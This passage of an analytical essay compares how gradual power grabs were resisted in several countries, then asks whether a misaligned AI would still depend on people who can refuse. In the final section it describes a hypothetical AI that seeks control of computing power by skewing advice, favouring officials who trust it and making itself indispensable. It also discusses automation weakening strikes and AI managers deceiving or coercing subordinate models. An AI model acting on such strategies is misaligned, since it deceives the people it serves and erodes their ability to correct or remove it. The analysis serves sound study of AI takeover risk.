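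The new constitution should give a better idea of how far Magyar will restrain himself. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet, reports on the government's bill for a 40-member drafting body that would include the opposition, universities and civil society groups. The political scientist Gábor Török sees the proposal as a sign of restraint, but notes that the body would have no decision-making power and that the government would write the final text. In June Magyar promised to put that text to a referendum, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

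The government also plans to change the electoral system. In ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele calls this one of the most urgent reforms and says the real test of democracy is the next election, not the first. Tisza now has the most to lose from a fairer system, because its 2026 vote would not have won it two-thirds of the seats under proportional rules.

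## Which conditions mattered, and whether there was really no trigger

No single condition explains the outcomes in both Hungary and Sri Lanka. Hungary's voters removed a government that had neutralised almost every court and official able to stop it, while Sri Lanka's judges and members of parliament restored a prime minister without an election.

The table compares what contributed to the main setback in each country. In Poland, Brazil and Hungary, the setback was a lost election, along with the failed attempt to annul the result in Brazil. In Israel it was the pause of March 2023, and in Sri Lanka it was the fall of Mahinda Rajapaksa's disputed government in December 2018. The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable.

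| Condition | Poland | Israel | Sri Lanka | Brazil | Hungary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losable election | Decisive | More than three years away | Not needed | Decisive | Decisive |
| Refusal | Minor | Decisive: reservists and strikers | Important: members of parliament withheld their votes | Decisive after the vote: two commanders | Minor |
| Clear rule and a willing court | Partial: mainly the EU's court | Not in March 2023 | Decisive | Important, though the court stretched some rules | Absent |
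| Independent power holders | Some: the president's vetoes, private television | Few | Important: parliament and its speaker | Decisive | Almost none |
| Insider defection | Minor | Important: the defence minister | Minor | Some: allies who accepted the result | Decisive: Péter Magyar |
| Outside pressure | Important: frozen EU money | Some: nervous investors | Important: frozen aid | Some: American warnings | Some: frozen EU money |
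| Trigger | Several, none decisive | Two | Two | Only in private until after the handover | None that passes the test |

Outside pressure was the only condition that helped in every country, but it was never decisive. It is easy to overrate because many governments survive it. Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, stayed in power through years of much harsher sanctions than Law and Justice (PiS) or Viktor Orbán faced.

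Every other condition was weak or missing in at least one success. Orbán lost even though Hungary had no independent constitutional court, PiS lost without a defector as important as Magyar, and Israel's protesters won their pause without an election.

The timing is more informative. In Israel and Sri Lanka, which both had a trigger, opponents forced the government back within twelve weeks. In Poland, Brazil and Hungary, the government stayed in office for four to 16 years and then lost a scheduled election. In all five countries, large numbers of people stopped the government only when a trigger or an election brought them together. Small groups managed it without either. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, suspended several of Jair Bolsonaro's measures one at a time, and its judges didn't have to guess how many other people would join them.

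### Five verdicts on the trigger

Israel and Sri Lanka clearly had triggers, if a trigger is an event that an observer could call alarming before knowing how people would respond. Neither leader was proceeding gradually at the time, so the two cases are weak evidence about gradual steps.

Brazil's trigger is less obvious. Bolsonaro's plan to annul the election was as alarming as any event in the five cases, but almost nobody knew about it. The few who did included the heads of the armed forces, whose support he needed most. When he showed them the plan, they could see exactly what he was asking for, much as a crowd can when tanks arrive outside parliament. So a trigger doesn't have to be public if the leader depends on only a few people. A public trigger came on 8 January 2023, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the capital, but Lula had already been president for a week, so the riot cannot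 explain why Bolsonaro lost.

Poland had several events that pass the test, including the court bills of July 2017 and the May 2023 law on Russian influence. The abortion ruling of October 2020 is harder to classify. The anger was predictable, but most people were angry about losing a right rather than about who controlled the Constitutional Tribunal.

None of these events removed PiS by itself. The party would probably have lost even without the law on Russian influence. Its defeat is much less certain without the abortion ruling, since a fairly small shift in votes would have cost the new coalition its majority. Someone who thinks triggers matter can therefore reasonably cite the Polish case as partial support.

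Hungary comes closest to a true counterexample. The best candidate for a trigger is the pardon scandal of February 2024, but the pardon was not a step in the power grab and gave Orbán no new power. The scandal mattered mostly because it gave one man an opening to leave Fidesz, and the election came 26 months later. One could still call the scandal a trigger, but then any government embarrassment would count, and most governments have one every few months.

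A more serious objection is that Hungarians may not have been resisting the power grab, since many voted because of prices, hospitals and corruption. The case still meets the standard of undoing steps that the government wanted to keep. But it is better evidence that people can end a gradual power grab without a trigger than that they can recognise such a power grab.

### How an election date can replace a trigger

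In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011; working paper 2006), James Fearon warns about steps too small to provide a clear signal, but he also describes a way around the problem.

In the 2006 version, a ruler divides a fixed sum among the citizens in each period and keeps the rest. Each citizen sees only their own share. Protesters suffer some loss, and the ruler falls only if enough people protest at once. Fearon supposes that people outside a protest don't notice it below a certain size. He proves that if nobody protests and nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour (a peaceful equilibrium), the ruler keeps everything. The ruler can always cheat one more citizen, because nobody else will see that citizen's protest. Gradual power grabs exploit the same weakness by alarming only a small group, such as 15 people, at each step.

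Elections change the result. Citizens vote for the ruler if they received their due and against if they did not. If the ruler cancels the vote, or loses and stays, everyone sees it and rebels. Suppose 100 is available in each period and the ruler values each period at 90% of the one before. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 once and is then removed. Keeping 10 in every period is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which also adds up to 100. The threat of rebellion can therefore make the ruler leave the citizens at most 90 in each period.

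The same mechanism helps the hundred people in the earlier example. After five small steps, 75 of them are alarmed, but no single step alarmed more than 15. On election day, each can vote against the leader without knowing what anyone else will do and, if the ballot is secret, without much risk. If all 75 do so, the leader loses. If the leader then refuses to go, everyone learns at the same moment that the leader is breaking the rules and that 75 people are opposed, which is more than the 40 needed to stop a power grab. The election date is not a trigger, because it alarms no one, but it lets scattered opponents act at the same time. A leader who loses must then either leave or create a trigger by staying.

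Elections also let people remove a leader without agreeing on what kind of leader they have. In another version of the model, citizens cannot tell whether they are poor because the ruler stole from them or because of bad luck. If there are no elections, they must sometimes go through a damaging rebellion against an honest ruler to deter dishonest ones. Elections give them a way to replace the ruler without rebelling. Hungarians who were angry about hospitals could vote against the government without deciding whether their country was still a democracy.

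An election is in one respect harder to win than a confrontation in the street, because winning it takes a majority. If 30 of the 75 alarmed people still prefer the leader's policies to the opposition's, the leader wins by 55 votes to 45, even though 45 people acting together could have stopped the power grab.

Fearon's result also rests on strong assumptions. Citizens must expect one another to rebel if the ruler defies the vote, but the same model has an equilibrium in which everyone expects nobody to protest, so nobody does. Citizens in the model care about their own share and have no party loyalty. The count must be honest and public. Fearon calls subtle fraud and control of the media the potential "Achilles' Heel" of the solution, because they leave people unsure whether the leader won. Election observers can help by giving everyone the same verdict, though he notes that many observer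 groups may issue conflicting ones.

### Learning what a leader wants

An election can stop a power grab only if voters want the leader gone, and early on they may have no good reason to. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2025), Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg model voters who oppose authoritarianism but cannot tell what their leader intends. A leader who wants to reform the courts, for example, may be an ideologue trying to pass strong policies or a closet autocrat trying to escape control. Nalepa explained in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* that closet autocrats seem to respect democratic institutions at first and differ from ideologues in how they later use the reform.

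Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, describe a 2021 version of the model with explicit payoffs, from which one can work out how much voters will tolerate. Let *r* be the size of the reform, from 0 to 1, and suppose the leader then moves policy by the same amount. Voters want a change of size *b* and lose (*r* − *b*)² if they get a different one. If the leader is a closet autocrat, they lose a further *r*². They think this has probability *p*. Replacing the leader means no change in policy, which costs them *b*². They therefore keep the leader as long as

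(*r* − *b*)² + *pr*² ≤ *b*², which simplifies to *r* ≤ 2*b*/(1 + *p*).

Voters who want a change of 0.4 and see a 10% chance of a closet autocrat will accept a reform of up to 0.73. If they put that chance at 50%, the limit falls to 0.53. So people who dislike autocracy can knowingly risk it to get policies they want, and some will regret it.

Small steps can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose voters initially see a 10% chance that their leader is a closet autocrat rather than an ideologue, and each new step is three times as likely to come from a closet autocrat. After two steps the probability is 50%, and after four it is 90%, although no single step was conclusive. This calculation isn't in the published model, but it shows how people could recognise a gradual power grab without a dramatic event. Poland's abortion ruling may have worked partly this way, by showing voters what a captured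 court could do.

The 2021 version treats voters as a single person, lets them remove the leader whenever they wish, and gives the challenger no strategy. A survey experiment that Chiopris and colleagues ran in Poland supported the model's predictions, but real voters begin with different suspicions and interpret the same step differently. Voters may also recognize the threat too late. Kaufman describes a similar trade-off for extremists who have not yet won office: as they get closer to power, the threat becomes clearer, but their opponents have fewer allies and institutions left to use against them.

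Warnings from the opposition may not speed up the public's learning much. In another model that Grillo and colleagues review, the politician who warns the public takes office if the public removes the ruler. That politician has a reason to give false warnings, so people discount true ones. Insiders may be so persuasive because they lack this incentive. A Hungarian police captain or a Brazilian air force commander, for example, had more to lose than to gain by speaking.

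### Opposition that nobody can see

People may also turn against a government long before they show it. Timur Kuran's 1991 article *Now Out of Never* uses this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. In Kuran's model, people who dislike a regime pretend to support it, and each joins the open opposition only once enough others have. This threshold, which nobody else can observe, depends on how much the person dislikes the regime, how dangerous it is to speak out and how unpleasant it is to keep lying.

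Suppose one person out of 100 will speak out against the government alone, another once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on. All 100 end up openly opposing the government. But if the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first person speaks and nobody follows. An observer would think the first population hated its government and the second was loyal, even though the two want almost exactly the same things.

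A tiny event, such as a joke that goes unpunished or a sign in a neighbour's window, can therefore release a great deal of opposition. No observer could have picked it out beforehand, so it isn't a trigger in the sense used here. If Kuran is right, people can suddenly act together without a trigger.

The model assumes that people can see how many others are openly opposed, that numbers make opposition safer, and that there is no secret ballot in which to show their real views. It describes the change of mood in Hungary's villages fairly well, but explains the election result less well, because Hungarians did have a secret ballot. The model is also hard to test, because thresholds can't be observed and almost any surprising revolution fits it afterwards.

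### Colombia and Venezuela

The conditions in the table might also be common where resistance failed, which would make them poor explanations of success. Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, compares Venezuela, where resistance to Hugo Chávez failed, with Colombia, where resistance to Álvaro Uribe succeeded. Both presidents tried to weaken the courts and legislature and to stay in office beyond two terms.

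This wasn't because Uribe was weaker than Chávez. Uribe remained extremely popular throughout his presidency, and his opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in Congress. In February 2002 just 35% of Venezuelans approved of Chávez. His opponents held a third of the seats, had friends in the army, controlled most of the media and had influence over the state oil company, PDVSA.

Gamboa attributes the difference to what the two oppositions did with these resources. She separates the channels they used from their goals. Opponents can work through elections, courts and legislatures, or outside them through strikes, boycotts and coups. They can try to block particular measures, which she calls a moderate goal, or to remove the president before the end of the term, which she calls a radical one. She thinks that pursuing a radical goal outside institutions is the dangerous combination,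 because it costs opponents sympathy and gives the government an excuse to repress them. Venezuela's opposition tried it three times:

| What Chávez's opponents did | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Coup, April 2002 | Chávez returned within two days. His approval rose to 45% by June, and about 200 officers lost their posts or rank. |
| Indefinite general strike, from December 2002 | The strike faded by February. Chávez replaced about 18,000 PDVSA employees with loyalists. |
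| Boycott of the 2005 legislative election | Chávez's side won every seat. Polls had suggested that the opposition could win about 30%. |

The average time for a government bill to pass the legislature fell from 217 days before the boycott to 37 days after it. The new legislature also replaced judges and election officials with loyalists, and in 2009 a referendum abolished limits on reelection.

Colombia's opposition used much less dramatic tactics. In 2002 Uribe proposed a referendum that would have shrunk Congress and brought forward its next election. His opponents demanded a roll-call vote on every part of all 16 questions, which lengthened the debates from the usual one to four sessions to about seven. Legislators used the time to remove some of the most dangerous parts. The opposition then asked people to abstain, and only two questions attracted enough voters to pass. A later bill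 would have allowed searches and arrests without a court order in terrorism cases. During the debate, opposition members made sure that the official record noted a procedural irregularity, which the Constitutional Court later relied on to strike the measure down.

The same court stopped Uribe's attempt at a third term in February 2010. Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, in *Democracy's "Near Misses"*, point out that Uribe had appointed four of its nine judges. The court found procedural faults in the planned referendum. It also held that allowing a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, because the president could choose so many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling, probably because the court was popular and because he expected his defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, to govern as Uribe wished. Santos won the presidency, broke with Uribe and restored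 the single-term limit after winning a second term himself.

Gamboa's comparison is persuasive about the coup, which nearly everyone agrees was a disaster for the Venezuelan opposition. It is less conclusive about the final outcome, because oil prices rose after the strike and gave Chávez a lot of money to spend. He had also replaced many judges and other officials in 1999, before his opponents attempted any of this. Most of the opponents in the five successes pursued moderate goals. Even Israel's reservists, who threatened to stop serving, were protesting a law, not trying to force Netanyahu out. But in 2022 Sri Lankan crowds forced out an elected president by occupying his residence, and parliament afterwards restored some limits on the presidency.

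Moderate methods can fail too. In *How Oppositions Fight Back*, Gamboa argues that they need strong support for democracy at home and abroad, which she says was lacking in El Salvador under Nayib Bukele. Venezuela's opposition contested the 2024 presidential election. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse*, Gamboa takes the results as a sign that opponents can win even under a highly authoritarian government, but adds that winning doesn't guarantee a transition. By then voters could no longer remove Maduro through an election, and he claimed victory and stayed in office.

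### Turkey after 2010

Turkey is a harder case for the list of conditions, because it had most of them at some point. Erdoğan's party lost its parliamentary majority in June 2015, but coalition talks failed, violence resumed, and the party regained its majority in a repeat election that November. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, which strengthened the president, as in Venezuela. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and in April 2017, under a state of emergency, 51% of voters approved a far more powerful presidency. *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) lists sweeping constitutional changes in such circumstances among the usual signs of an advanced power grab, because opponents can no longer make their case properly.

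Turkey had triggers as well. In 2019 the election board annulled Ekrem İmamoğlu's victory in the Istanbul mayoral election, which he had won by about 13,000 votes. He won the rerun by about 800,000. In March 2025 the authorities arrested him just before his party chose him as its presidential candidate. Huge crowds protested, but a court sent him to jail. People responded to both events, but they had an election in which to act only in 2019.

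Turkey's 2023 presidential election is the more troubling comparison. Inflation had passed 85% the previous autumn, much higher than in Hungary. Six opposition parties united behind one candidate, and two of their leaders were former allies of Erdoğan, one a former prime minister and the other a former economy minister. Erdoğan still won the runoff with 52%. The defectors had brought few voters with them, whereas Magyar brought many. Defection therefore seems to help mainly when the government's supporters are ready to follow, which is hard to tell in advance.

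A court that is willing to restrain the government can make matters worse. *Opening Up Democratic Spaces* (Riedl, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) finds that when Turkey's constitutional court tried to do so, it damaged its own image and rallied Erdoğan's supporters. Colombia's court could defy a popular president partly because the court was popular too.

### Near misses

Ginsburg and Huq study democracies that deteriorated and then at least partly recovered within a few years. They point out that slow erosion gives parties, judges and officials time to respond, which a coup does not. Once a coup is under way, its outcome depends on whether the plotters already have enough force. The argument that gradual power grabs meet weak resistance leaves out the extra time opponents have to respond.

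One of their cases resembles Hungary's. Mahinda Rajapaksa had concentrated power in Sri Lanka for nine years when he called an early presidential election for January 2015. Maithripala Sirisena, his health minister, broke with him the next day and ran with support from almost 50 parties and civil society groups. After losing, Rajapaksa considered declaring an emergency and annulling the vote, but army and police leaders resisted and the attorney general objected. A gradual power grab therefore ended in an election, with an insider as the challenger and no obvious trigger. The case is much better evidence against the argument than Sirisena's own attempt in 2018. Ginsburg and Huq suspect that after a third term Rajapaksa might have been too strong for any insider to challenge. They could be right about Sri Lanka, though Orbán lost to a former insider at the end of his fourth consecutive term.

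Finland is less relevant because the threat was open and came from outside the government, so the threat itself was the trigger. The far-right Lapua movement, which began in 1929, marched 12,000 people to Helsinki, kidnapped opponents and in 1932 gathered armed men to demand a new government. Although the movement had backed his election, President Svinhufvud ordered its leaders' arrest and told its followers by radio to disperse.

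Ginsburg and Huq conclude from these cases that party leaders and unelected officials matter more than voters. That may partly reflect which cases they chose. Voters did much more than officials to end the power grabs in Poland and Hungary, and Sri Lanka's generals had an election result to defend in 2015 only because people had voted for Sirisena.

### Five cases, picked for how they ended

The table covers seven conditions but only five countries. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. The conditions also overlap. An independent court helps keep it possible for the government to lose elections, a trigger encourages refusal, and insiders defect more readily when the government is polling badly. Comparing five cases isn't enough to work out how much each condition contributed, especially when all five were included because the government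 suffered a setback.

The ratings also benefit from hindsight. In July 2023, Riedl and colleagues compared 15 countries and described Poland as a case of partial backsliding without recovery. They grouped Hungary with Turkey and Venezuela as severe cases, in which no opposition strategy had proved very effective. That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. PiS lost an election three months later, and Orbán lost one within three years.

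A better design would compare countries that suffered a power grab with similar ones that did not. Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, does this for 50 episodes of backsliding, using 21 comparisons that each try to isolate one factor. No single formal institution clearly lowered the chance that backsliding would begin, but lower ideological polarisation did. The study covers how power grabs start, not how they end, and finding no effect in 50 episodes does not prove there is none. Still, the table omits polarisation, which may have mattered. Poland's Third Way and Magyar both helped by giving conservatives an opposition they were willing to vote for.

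### The premise that fails

Stopping a power grab often, but not always, takes many people acting together. A majority on a nine-judge court stopped Uribe's third term, and two commanders may have stopped Bolsonaro's coup. Even so, the judges' ruling and the commanders' refusal would have had little effect if everyone else had ignored them.

The premise that people act together only in response to a trigger is clearly false. Hungary in 2026 and Sri Lanka in 2015 are the best counterexamples, and Poland and Brazil are partial ones. An election date can also coordinate people, and voters can use it without first agreeing that democracy is in danger.

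The claim that gradual steps supply no trigger holds up fairly well. Israel in 2023 and Sri Lanka in 2018 had triggers because their leaders stopped being gradual. Leaders sometimes misjudge a step, as PiS did with the law on Russian influence, and a series of small steps can slowly reveal what a leader wants. But Somer and McCoy are probably right that opponents usually react late because they are looking for the kind of open violation a careful leader avoids.

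Gradual power grabs tend to meet weak resistance between elections. PiS kept its judges for years, Orbán rewrote a constitution, and Netanyahu's coalition passed separately much of what it could not pass as a package. The most important steps are therefore those that make it impossible for a leader to lose an election. After that, opponents again need a trigger, and Venezuela in 2024 and Turkey in 2025 show that even a trigger may not be enough.

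## Whether an AI would still depend on people who can refuse

In all five countries, the government needed something other people could withhold, such as votes, pilots or a parliamentary majority. A misaligned AI would also need people at first, at least to give it tasks and pay for its electricity. Whether they could stop it would depend on how much of their work it could do without them, and on who controlled the machines that replaced them.

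### The scenario

Suppose a government uses an AI system to summarise intelligence, draft regulations and choose which companies to audit. It does the work well, so ministers give it more. But in training it picked up a goal that nobody intended, such as controlling as much computing power as it can. It overstates the case for new data centres, drafts purchasing rules that favour it, and writes better briefings for officials who trust it than for those who don't, all without hacking anything or threatening anyone. The trusting officials get promoted. After ten years the state can hardly collect taxes or plan a military exercise without the system, and officials with the legal authority to do so have approved every step.

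The AI might act through a human leader, such as a president who relies on its advice and weakens the courts at its suggestion. Voters can still remove that president and prosecutors can still charge her, so the experience of the five countries applies fairly well. But the AI might remain in place after she leaves office and make itself just as useful to her successor.

Alternatively, an AI might have influence without holding any office. Thousands of people in ministries, banks and newsrooms would each let it decide a few small questions, and replacing any one of these people would change very little. Opponents would have no ruler to vote out or put on trial. Poland and Hungary faced nothing much like this, and it is probably harder to resist than power held through an office.

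### The argument that automation removes leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI planned to take it. States and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government can't entirely ignore the taxpayers, clerks and soldiers it needs, but it needs them less as AI takes over their work. Competition makes it hard to avoid replacing people, because a company or an army that keeps slower humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. The losses also reinforce each other, because people who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder to protect what they still earn.

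In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a related argument about human plotters. A president, general or company executive who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person, openly or secretly, could do that work instead. Such a plotter starts with the authority to decide where AI is used, which a misaligned AI lacks. But replacing soldiers with AI would also remove the people best placed to stop the AI, so a human coup could make an AI's power grab easier.

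In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is nevertheless sceptical of the broader argument. Davidson argues that people who lost their wages could still own shares and tax AI companies, and that the heads of governments and AI companies would want to stay in charge. Truthful AI advisers could warn those leaders if they were losing control. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people.

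This objection doesn't apply to the scenario above, which assumes a misaligned AI. But Davidson is probably right that a few people at the top would still be able to refuse long after most people had lost that ability. Their ability to refuse would give everyone else some protection against an AI, but none against those few people themselves.

In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that someone can keep formal power without real power. British officials have collected customs duties in the king's name for centuries, but the king now has little say over what they collect or how the government spends it. Another participant objected that English kings had not lost their power quietly. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The history suggests that people fight over real power when they notice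 it shifting. But both sides in the English Civil War had to recruit soldiers, who could desert.

Kulveit also pointed out that shares and taxes are only worth something if the state enforces property rights and tax law. Wages give people some protection if that enforcement stops. As another reply put it, someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

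In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) offers a different criticism, from sociology, that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. These scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects something similar with AI, perhaps a struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and the people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

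It is fair to criticize any forecast in which nobody objects, but people can be furious and still have no leverage. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, could bargain because studios still needed scripts from them. As automation spreads, people have more reason to resist but less to withhold, so resistance has a much better chance if it starts early.

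### Elections

Elections ended the power grabs in Poland, Brazil and Hungary because the leaders' powers came with their offices and enough officials accepted the winner. An election would work in much the same way against an AI that acts through a leader, provided the leader could still lose. That depends on the people who count the votes and the police who would have to obey the winner. An AI could help a leader stay in power by taking over those jobs.

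Voters could not directly vote out an AI that held no elected office. A new government would inherit it, as Donald Tusk's government inherited around 3,000 disputed judges from Law and Justice, along with staff who no longer knew how to work without it. Voters could still elect a party that promised to remove the AI, and parliament could still cancel the contracts.

The AI could survive such a vote without rigging anything if it were so useful that the new ministers decided to keep it once they saw what the state would lose by removing it. Elections therefore remain a real check as long as the state has another way to get the work done, whether with people or a different AI.

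### A strike with fewer strikers

Suppose a country has a general strike like Israel's in March 2023. One hundred workers do equal shares of the essential work, and the government gives way if less than half of it gets done. If 70 of them strike, only 30% gets done, so the government gives way.

If machines do a third of the work and 70% of the human workers strike, the machines still do 33% of the total and the other workers do 20%. With 53% of the work getting done, the government can just about hold out. If machines do nine tenths of the work, the same strike hardly matters because it stops only 7% of the total.

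If *a* is the share of the work that is automated and *s* is the share of the remaining workers who strike, the share of the work still done is 1 − *s*(1 − *a*). This falls below half only if *s* is greater than 0.5/(1 − *a*).

| Work automated | Work still done if 70% of workers strike | Share of workers who must strike to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | More than 50% |
| One third | 53% | More than 75% |
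| Nine tenths | 93% | Impossible |

The threshold of one half is invented. Real governments often give way much sooner, because they compare what they would lose by holding out with what they would lose by conceding. But automation still makes a strike harder to win, and then impossible to win once machines can do the minimum by themselves.

The calculation also assumes that one kind of work can make up for another, which is often false. Suppose the last tenth of the work is repairing the machines that run the ports, trains and power stations, all of which would stop within a day without repairs. Ten technicians would then have as much leverage as the whole workforce once had, and they could agree on a plan in a single meeting. They would also be easier to bribe, arrest or replace. An AI that planned ahead would try to automate their jobs first, or persuade the government to train spare technicians.

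Owners could matter more than workers in an automated economy. Many large Israeli employers supported the 2023 strike, and a company that owns automated machines can switch them off without asking anyone to walk out. A misaligned AI would therefore have to stop owners from controlling their machines or make switching them off too expensive.

AI is still well short of doing a third of all essential work, though it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on projects meant to represent real remote work across the economy. In October 2025 the best model completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and newer models have come out since. AI companies rely on their own models more heavily than most employers do, and already use them to write much of their code. But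 the index covers only remote work, and much of the work that stopped in Israel, at the airport and in hospitals, had to be done in person.

Refusal by soldiers would also matter less, for similar reasons. A leader with autonomous aircraft would depend less on reservist pilots like Israel's, and one whose orders went straight to machines could ignore reluctant commanders like Brazil's. People would still have to fuel, arm and repair the aircraft, at least until machines did that too.

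### Courts

Sri Lanka's judges had a precise rule to enforce against Maithripala Sirisena, but no comparable rule limits how often a minister may follow an adviser's recommendations. Parliaments could, for example, require a named official to make certain decisions and give reasons for them. Judges could then order a ministry to stop using an AI system that was making those decisions instead.

Courts would still need people to carry out their orders, as Sri Lanka's Election Commission did when it stopped preparing for the January 2019 election. If an AI had been making the preparations, the order would have had to reach someone who could switch the AI off and check that it had stopped. A misaligned AI would benefit if nobody there understood it well enough to do so.

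Courts would be more useful against an AI that acted through a leader, because they could put the leader on trial. A leader who used AI to plot would leave fewer witnesses than Jair Bolsonaro did, but investigators might find a record of every instruction.

### Rival power holders, and a supplier that refused

Brazil's Congress, governors and judges could block Bolsonaro because they made their decisions separately. If they had all taken advice from the same AI, they might have lost much of that independence. An AI could weaken the checks on its power this way without removing anyone from office. Using models from several developers would restore some independence, as long as the models didn't share the same faults or work together.

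A dispute in the United States shows what can happen when one AI supplier refuses. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove some of its limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused, citing the risks of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (quoted in Hall, *The Dictatorship Eval*). Hegseth had a point about accountability, since Americans can vote out the government that runs their armed forces but not the directors of a private company.

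The refusal inconvenienced the military because Claude was one of its main AI tools for research and intelligence analysis, and was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform for sorting and analysing data. The department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. In early October, the South Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using them, later than planned because Claude was built into several systems.

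But other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. Generals were already calling small AI firms by April (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's main AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the department was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A federal appeals court then upheld the designation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), although a court in California had ruled against a parallel one in August.

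A single supplier's refusal therefore delayed the government but did not stop it. To stop it, most of the capable suppliers would have had to refuse together, and each would have worried that a competitor would take the contract. The companies faced the same coordination problem as citizens.

The same competition helps against a misaligned AI, because an organisation that can replace one company's model with another's in eight months does not depend completely on either. The department did not try to replace AI with people, which would have been much harder.

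### What an AI would still need from people

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialised machinery and materials from other countries. To do without people, an AI would need robots able to run that whole supply chain. Automating office work is much easier, so an AI could gain a great deal of political influence while still depending on people for physical work such as electrical maintenance.

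That dependence is a strong reason to doubt that people would soon lose all their leverage. But the electricians would have to know there was something to refuse. Most people who supply a data centre are doing an ordinary job for an ordinary company, and they couldn't tell from a delivery of transformers that the AI running there was misaligned. The AI would also need only some of them to keep working, and it could pay them well.

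Developers are in a better position to act because they can withdraw a model or train it differently. Governments can also make them restrict access. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 that initially banned foreign nationals from using it and a related model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. This shows that officials and a developer can restrict a leading model quickly when they want to.

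Restricting a model is harder once people rely on it. The Department of Defense took eight months to stop using Anthropic's products even though it had replacements. A developer also loses revenue when it withdraws a model, and if its own engineers depend on that model, it may struggle to build the next one. Some models cannot be recalled because the developer has published them for anyone to download or because thieves have copied them. A developer can retrain only the copies it still controls, and retraining helps only if the developer can tell whether the fault is gone.

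### AI systems that refuse

AI systems could also refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed. Claude should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. It should judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by whether the methods are fair, whether elections, courts or other checks still apply, and whether people are acting openly.

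Refusal would be easier to coordinate among copies of an AI model than among people. A citizen has to guess whether others will join in, whereas the copies have had the same training and will tend to respond alike. If Claude reliably refused one kind of request, it could do so in a thousand offices at once without anyone organizing it. However, the copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Among a thousand soldiers, a few may refuse an order that the rest accept, but copies of one model are much less likely to disagree.

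In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian rulers have done. When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always resisted and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did, but Grok 4 complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judges, but the gap between models is large. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post about a later version of the test with 20 models, reports refusal rates of 91% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Someone planning a power grab could choose the obedient model, although Llama 4 Maverick can barely code, according to the post.

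An AI that refuses may also have to deal with an AI manager. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, tested what a managing model does when a subordinate model will not complete a task. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success. If the managing model hides a refusal, the humans above it may never learn of it.

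The constitution also limits how far refusal can go. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, but it must not lie, sabotage work or escape to resist its legitimate overseers or prevent them from pausing it. The overseers can therefore replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't, much as the Department of Defense replaced its supplier. Anthropic makes an exception if someone steals the model, or if people inside the company bypass its official decision-making, because Claude's instructions would no longer come from a legitimate source.

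Anthropic had a good reason for this limit. An AI that resisted correction whenever it thought it was right would be dangerous if its judgment was faulty, and a misaligned AI might be sure of its judgment. Giving AI systems more freedom to defy people makes it harder for a person to grab power but easier for an AI to do so. Passive refusal is a sensible compromise, but it protects people less than a stubborn general would against a leader who controls the developer.

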